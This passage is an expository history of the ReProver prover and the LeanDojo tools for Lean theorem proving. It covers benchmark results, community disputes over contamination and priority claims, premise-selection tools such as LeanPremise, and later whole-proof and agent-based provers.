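Yang and colleagues also tested ReProver, without further training, on two sets of problems from outside mathlib. It proved 26.5% of the test half of miniF2F, a set of formalized competition problems. Polu's prover had reached 25.9% before it began learning from its own proofs and 29.6% afterwards. ReProver's 0.6-point lead over the first score amounts to one or two of the 244 problems, so it roughly matched the earlier version of Polu's prover with far less training.

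This is the closest the paper comes to comparing ReProver with the earlier Lean provers, and the comparison is imperfect because Polu's team used lean-gym, which may have lowered their prover's score. Yang's team did not compare ReProver with Lample's prover, which had 64 attempts at each problem. ReProver took a day just to attempt the whole test set once. The experiments therefore give good evidence that retrieval improves ReProver, but they cannot show that ReProver was better than its predecessors.

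ProofNet consists of formalized exercises from undergraduate textbooks. ReProver proved 48 of 349, or 13.8%, the first reported theorem-proving result on this dataset. Many problems in both sets had no Lean proof at the time, and ReProver found 33 new proofs for miniF2F and 39 for ProofNet. These add up to 72, but the paper's introduction gives a total of 65. Some of the new proofs are very short. For example, ReProver used the single tactic `norm_num [pow_succ]`, which does arithmetic with the help of a lemma about powers, to prove that 2²⁰¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 10.

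The version of ReProver without retrieval could not find three of the 39 new ProofNet proofs. One of the three shows that the nonzero elements of a finite field multiply to −1. Mathlib already contains this fact as `finite_field.prod_univ_units_id_eq_neg_one`, so the proof only cites it. Another proves the parallelogram law, ‖*x* + *y*‖² + ‖*x* − *y*‖² = 2‖*x*‖² + 2‖*y*‖². It expands the two squares on the left with two library lemmas and finishes with `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities.

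Junyan Xu checked the ProofNet proofs by hand, and the new proofs helped ProofNet's developers find and fix problems in the formal statements of seven theorems. Some of the 48 proofs may therefore not establish the result in the original textbook exercise.

### Contamination and the claim to be first

Many of the benchmark's proofs were on GitHub before September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 may have seen them. Seeing them would have raised its score, but ReProver still did much better.

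On Zulip, Jason Rute raised the same question about ReProver. He and his co-authors had found a surprising amount of contamination in the data for Han's prover, so he suggested checking ByT5's data, which is public. Yang replied that the risk was smaller than for earlier provers because ByT5 was trained on a 2020 collection of web text chosen for its natural languages, not for code. He agreed that a check would be useful, but his team did not have the disk space for such a large dataset. The paper reports no such check. However, many of the benchmark's theorems are newer than 2020, and the version without retrieval started from the same ByT5 model, so contamination is unlikely to explain the gain from retrieval.

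The team had also announced ReProver as the first prover based on a large language model to use retrieval for premise selection. Xu objected that Magnushammer already worked with Thor, a language-model prover for Isabelle. When Thor's model outputs a "hammer" token, Magnushammer retrieves premises and tries them with a fixed list of tactics. Mikuła and colleagues reported that replacing Thor's premise selector with Magnushammer raised Thor's success rate from 57.0% to 71.0% on theorems from Isabelle's proof archive.

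Yang conceded that the wording could mislead and promised to change it. He explained that Thor's model never receives the retrieved premises, whereas ReProver's generator takes them as input. This difference doesn't make ReProver's approach better, since a fixed tactic can take hundreds of premises at once, while ReProver's generator has room for 10 to 15.

Rute pointed to an even earlier candidate, "Retrieval-Augmented Proof Step Synthesis", which Christian Szegedy, Markus Rabe and Henryk Michalewski presented in 2021 at AITP, a conference on artificial intelligence and theorem proving. Yang said his team had known of it but had found too little detail for a fair comparison. AITP limited abstracts to two pages and did not treat them as archival publications. Kim Morrison thought the team should mention the work anyway and found Yang's explanation "a bit self-serving", especially as many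 mathematicians were already skeptical of machine-learning papers. Yang agreed to mention it.

The final paper cites the abstract only as one of several works that recognize premise selection as a challenge. Its discussion of related work makes the narrower claim that ReProver was the first prover to learn how to use the premises it retrieves, but its list of contributions still calls ReProver the first retrieval-augmented language model for theorem proving.

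## The open release and its later use

In their abstract, Yang and colleagues call their provers the first open-source ones that are based on large language models and use no proprietary datasets. The Lean users who disputed the claim that ReProver was the first prover with retrieval did not dispute this one. Yang and colleagues argued that private code, private data and high computing costs were keeping other researchers out of the field. So they published the software for extracting data and running Lean, the benchmark, the trained models and documentation under the MIT license, which allows commercial and academic reuse.

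The team also released a plugin that let ChatGPT start a proof in Lean and run tactics through LeanDojo's interface. Yang confirmed on Zulip that the plugin had no connection to ReProver, so it did not help ChatGPT choose premises.

NeurIPS selected the paper for an oral presentation, which only a small share of accepted papers receive. Lean users on Zulip also mostly welcomed the work, but some wanted tools they could use while writing proofs.

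### Premise suggestions for Lean users

Kim Morrison got the retriever's demonstration running within hours of the announcement, but could not see how to use it in practice. The sample code ranked eight hard-coded premises, whereas someone writing a proof has only a goal and the whole of mathlib. Morrison called a tool that only proposes relevant premises "a fundamental missing component in the Lean tactic ecosystem" and a much higher priority than anything based on language models. Morrison thought it was still too early to expect much from those. A good premise selector could instead support Lean's conventional automation.

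Yang replied that his team had built the infrastructure for machine-learning experiments, not interactive use, but that others could write their own and use the models with it. He had suggested to several students a project to run the models inside Lean, but only the most junior, Peiyang Song, was interested. Yang thought the obstacle was less a technical problem than a mismatch between the two communities' priorities.

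Song's project became Lean Copilot, which Song, Yang and Anima Anandkumar described in a 2024 paper. It runs ReProver's models inside Lean, so a user who is stuck can call `suggest_tactics` and see candidate next steps in the editor. Lean Copilot gave working users a tool, but it only partly met Morrison's request. Zhu and colleagues note that it could not take in new premises, such as a lemma the user had just written.

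The retriever also remained hard to use. In April 2025, Aranha asked much the same question on Zulip as Morrison had (*a question about premise retrieval using lean dojo*, 2025). Another user explained that Aranha would first have to trace the project with LeanDojo and then collect the text of every premise from the resulting files. Aranha tried this, but the tracing failed, probably because the project used a newer version of Lean than LeanDojo supported. A month later, *Lean-SMT* (2025), a paper on connecting Lean to automatic solvers, still found no premise selector "readily available in Lean", though it mentioned some initial work.

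Zhu's team released a premise selector, LeanPremise, in June 2025 as part of LeanHammer. LeanPremise passes its suggestions to Aesop, an existing search tactic, which tries to apply them directly. Aesop can also send a goal and its suggested premises to an external prover. If that prover succeeds, another tactic uses the premises it needed to build a proof that Lean can check. This is close to the combination of premise selection and conventional automation that Morrison had wanted. Morrison helped make it possible by writing an interface for premise selectors in Lean itself, and also adapted MePo, a selector from Isabelle that uses no neural network.

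LeanPremise ranks premises by cosine similarity, as ReProver's retriever does, but is trained differently. ReProver's retriever is trained to predict which premises a person named in the next tactic, while LeanPremise is trained to predict which premises the whole proof used, including those that automation found without anyone naming them. LeanPremise's loss also favors scoring a correct premise above the others in the batch, instead of pushing every similarity towards 1 or 0.

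Zhu and colleagues retrained ReProver's retriever on their own split of mathlib and ran LeanHammer with each selector. They tested four configurations of the hammer on 500 theorems.

| Premise selector | R@32 (%) | Proved by the full hammer (%) | Proved by at least one configuration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| ReProver | 38.7 | 12.0 | 22.3 |
| MePo | 42.1 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| LeanPremise, largest model | 72.7 | 30.1 | 33.3 |
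| Premises from the human proof | 100 | 41.0 | 43.0 |

The full hammer proved fewer theorems with premises suggested by ReProver than with no suggestions, because Aesop applied them directly. When only the external prover received the premises, ReProver raised the success rate from 16.9% to 20.5%. A premise that helps with the next tactic, such as a definition to unfold, may be of little use to a program that has to finish the proof, and trying it takes time.

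The test therefore favors LeanPremise, which was trained for this job, and it does not measure how well ReProver's retriever serves ReProver's own tactic generator. Still, the results support Morrison's priorities. MePo, which needs no training, was more useful to the hammer than ReProver's neural retriever, and LeanPremise had 82 million parameters to ReProver's 218 million.

*Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean* (2025) stays closer to ReProver's original task. It adds a second neural network that also processes a graph of links among premises and between premises and the contexts of proofs. This raised R@10 on LeanDojo's test set from 39.6% to 50.0%, so ReProver's retriever had left a lot of room for improvement even on the data it was built for.

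### What later step-by-step provers reused

LeanDojo's data has been used more widely than its retriever. Lin, Sun and colleagues (*Lean-STaR*, 2024) trained a prover on 231,240 examples from the Lean 4 benchmark. They wanted the model to write a short thought in ordinary language before each tactic, but mathlib contains only the tactics. So they gave GPT-4 proof states with the human-written tactics, asked what reasoning might have led to each tactic, and collected about 52,000 thoughts. They then had the prover attempt theorems and trained it on its successful proofs.

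Lean-STaR's model proved 30.6% of 320 theorems from the novel-premises test set after ordinary training on tactics, 35.6% with thoughts and 39.4% after practice. It improved without a retriever, even though the premises were supposed to be unfamiliar. However, its base model had already trained on Lean code and may have seen some of those premises in use.

*LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) says that Yang's team also converted miniF2F to Lean 4. Researchers report scores on this version for many later provers.

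In *LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving Hinges on Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a tool called DoBeVi from a reduced version of LeanDojo's interaction software. They kept the code that locates a theorem in its file and the special tactic that runs other tactics there. They removed premise tracking, which their prover did not need, and added recovery from crashes and timeouts.

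Lai and colleagues' prover scores proof states by summing log-likelihoods, as ReProver does, but considers fewer tactics per state as the search goes deeper. It proved 60.7% of miniF2F and 21.2% of ProofNet, compared with ReProver's 26.5% and 13.8%. They attribute much of its success to synthetic training data, which they generated by having a model try many tactics on each proof state. An earlier design, in which one model picked a tactic and another filled in the premises, failed because the second model often produced incomplete premises or invalid Lean. They suggest that retrieval like ReProver's might work better, but their finished prover takes only the proof state as input.

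Two projects did keep retrieval. LeanAgent continues to train ReProver's retriever on one Lean project after another. According to *LeanDojo-v2* (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026), LeanAgent judges a theorem's difficulty by the length of its proof and starts with the projects that have the most easy theorems. REAL-Prover looks up theorems in mathlib at every proof step, as ReProver does, but with a different retrieval system. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, credit its retrieval with an improvement of more than 10% over earlier step-by-step provers on FATE-M, a set of algebra problems. With 64 attempts per problem, REAL-Prover solved 56.7% of the set, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs, solved 62.7%.

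### Provers that write whole proofs

Three of the best-known open provers of 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2, write a complete proof in one output. They need Lean only to check the result, so they don't need LeanDojo's ability to return to an earlier proof state and try another tactic. Yang is a co-author of Goedel-Prover-V2.

Kripner and colleagues point out that this simplicity requires a more powerful model, because the model has to predict the effect of each tactic on the goal unaided. In their view, whole-proof provers pulled ahead because they benefited directly from progress in general language models, while step-by-step provers lacked good tools and data.

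Goedel-Prover-V2 reintroduced some feedback from Lean by using the compiler's error messages to revise the whole proof. This helped it outperform DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with models about 20 times smaller. DeepSeek's developers had improved their training data differently, by splitting hard theorems into subgoals and turning the solved ones into examples of step-by-step reasoning.

ReProver's retrieval is not well suited to whole-proof generation, because it ranks premises against the current proof state. In the gcd proof, a whole-proof model would need `mod_self` at the start, before the remainder appears in any goal. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) reports that selectors designed for the next step recover fewer of the premises a complete proof needs, and attributes this to a mismatch of purpose rather than a defect. Its method first sketches a proof strategy, then searches for the lemmas in that sketch.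 If the library lacks a planned lemma, the system changes the plan.

The checker also has to be reliable. Kripner and colleagues built their software on Lean REPL, a tool for sending code to Lean from another program. Lean REPL did not originally pass all its results through Lean's kernel, and it accepted 12 incorrect proofs of miniF2F problems that their prover found. They caught the mistakes by running the finished proofs through Lean separately.

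### How agents find lemmas

By early 2026, the leading provers were language-model agents that wrote proofs, read Lean's errors, searched the library and tried again. Some, such as Seed-Prover 1.5, still used a model trained specially for Lean, but others did well with a general-purpose model. Requena and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent, AxProverBase, around Claude Opus 4.5 and compared it with published results on PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate competition problems, and FATE-H, a harder set of algebra problems.

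| Prover | PutnamBench (%) | FATE-H (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | 1.5 (192 attempts) | 2.0 (64 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7.1 (1,024 attempts) | 3.0 (64 attempts) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 13.0 (184 attempts) | 2.0 (64 attempts) |
| AxProverBase | 54.7 (1 attempt) | 66.0 (1 attempt) |
| Hilbert | 70.0 (1,840 attempts) | Not reported |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 87.9 | 80.0 |

A single AxProverBase attempt can include 50 rounds of revision, so attempt counts are not directly comparable. But the gap between the first three provers and the agents is far too large to be explained by how attempts are counted.

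Numina-Lean-Agent, which combines Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with tools for Lean, solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) budgeted about $50 for most problems, but about $1,000 for the most expensive. Work has since moved well past competition problems, and by October 2026 OpenAI was publishing Lean code with some of its new research results.

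These agents search the library much as a person would. Many use Lean-LSP-MCP, a program that gives a language model access to Lean's proof states and error messages, and to several search engines. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes an agent that can use LeanSearch to find lemmas from a description in ordinary language, or Loogle to find them by the form of their statements. To find `mod_self`, it could search LeanSearch for "a number modulo itself is zero" or Loogle for the pattern `?n % ?n`. Loogle covers the newest mathlib, so the agent can find lemmas that its language model never saw in training. Numina-Lean-Agent also uses Loogle, along with a search of local files and LeanDex, in which another agent interprets the query.

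Developers have also improved these search engines by studying what users ask for. *Lean Finder V2* (2026) says the first Lean Finder was trained on queries modeled on Lean users' discussions, then on feedback about which results people preferred. *h1* (2026) instead describes a prover instructed to use `grep_mathlib`, a plain text search of mathlib's source code. A capable model can guess part of a lemma's name, read the results and search again, which ReProver's generator could not do.

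The measured benefit of library search varies a lot:

- In category theory, an abstract field that relies heavily on library definitions, *LeanCat* (2025) tested an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro. Without search it solved 7.5% of medium problems and none of the hardest. With search it solved 17.5% of the medium ones and some of the hardest.
- On 100 problems from PutnamBench, Requena and colleagues found that search helped, but less than revising failed proofs or keeping notes on past attempts.
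- In proofs that computer programs are correct, *WybeCoder* (2026) found no improvement from search, only extra computing. The developers had added search because their agents' poor knowledge of Lean's library seemed to be holding them back.

The results involve different models and search tools as well as different subjects, so no single explanation is certain. The first two suggest that search matters most when a proof depends on specialized parts of the library. Competition problems more often need an ingenious argument from familiar facts. Liu and colleagues did not measure the effect of search separately, but when they removed the tool that drafts proofs in ordinary language, Numina-Lean-Agent solved only 4 of the 12 Putnam problems.

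Agents use search when they have it. In *AutoformBench* (2026), a test on advanced mathematics, Claude Code called the search tool Loogle on 301 of 341 problems. But more searching did not guarantee success. On Bézout's theorem, which counts the points where curves meet, a simpler agent made 55 Loogle calls and left the core of the proof unfinished. Claude Code made 38 calls, wrote about four times as much Lean and completed the proof.

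### From LeanDojo to LeanDojo-v2

LeanDojo's interface for running tactics stopped working with Lean 4.12.0, and users were still running into the problem in 2025. That September, Koopman (2025) asked in *LeanDojo tracing and caching* for help using LeanDojo to train a prover by trial and error. Yang invited him to report the problem, but also suggested Lean REPL, Pantograph and Kimina Lean Server as alternatives. In December, Yang wrote on Zulip that he still updated the data extractor from time to time, but would not add features or restore interaction with recent versions of Lean.

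The developers have since deprecated LeanDojo and direct users to LeanDojo-v2. Hsiang's team, led from Caltech, presented the new library at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025 and published a longer account in November 2026. Anandkumar is an author of both LeanDojo papers, but Yang did not work on the second. LeanDojo-v2 keeps the original data extraction and uses Pantograph to run tactics and search for proofs. It can also train other language models on the extracted data and generate whole proofs. A companion editor, Lean4Code, lets mathematicians trace a project without writing code.

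LeanDojo-v2 also makes Lean Copilot easier to install. The old version had to build software for running models on the user's computer, which took more than ten minutes. LeanDojo-v2 can instead request suggestions from a larger model over the internet, which takes seconds to set up.

Hsiang and colleagues justify the training features by saying that ready-made language models cannot prove complex theorems in Lean and need training on the relevant field. AxProverBase had no such training, yet it did far better on algebra than DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2, which had been trained this way. This is strong evidence against the claim as a general rule. Training may still help a small model that has to run on little compute, or a project with many definitions of its own, but their paper reports no experiments showing this.

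In the May 2026 MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao calls LeanDojo "the default environment for Lean ML work". This description is defensible for training data, because LeanDojo's extraction and benchmark have outlasted most of the project's other parts. It does not fit the software for running proofs, which by then had been incompatible with new versions of Lean for more than a year. Yao also writes that most recent work with general-purpose models uses Lean-LSP-MCP.

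Shen and Shi (2026), in *Keep the Proof State Live*, discuss Pantograph, Kimina Lean Server and other current tools for interacting with Lean, and mention LeanDojo only for its retrieval-augmented prover. They aim to speed up programs that try many tactics in parallel. A common setup reloads mathlib and rechecks the earlier part of the proof for each tactic, which takes over a minute even for simple theorems. By saving the proof state once and copying it, they made the search 14 times faster on average across 45 test problems.
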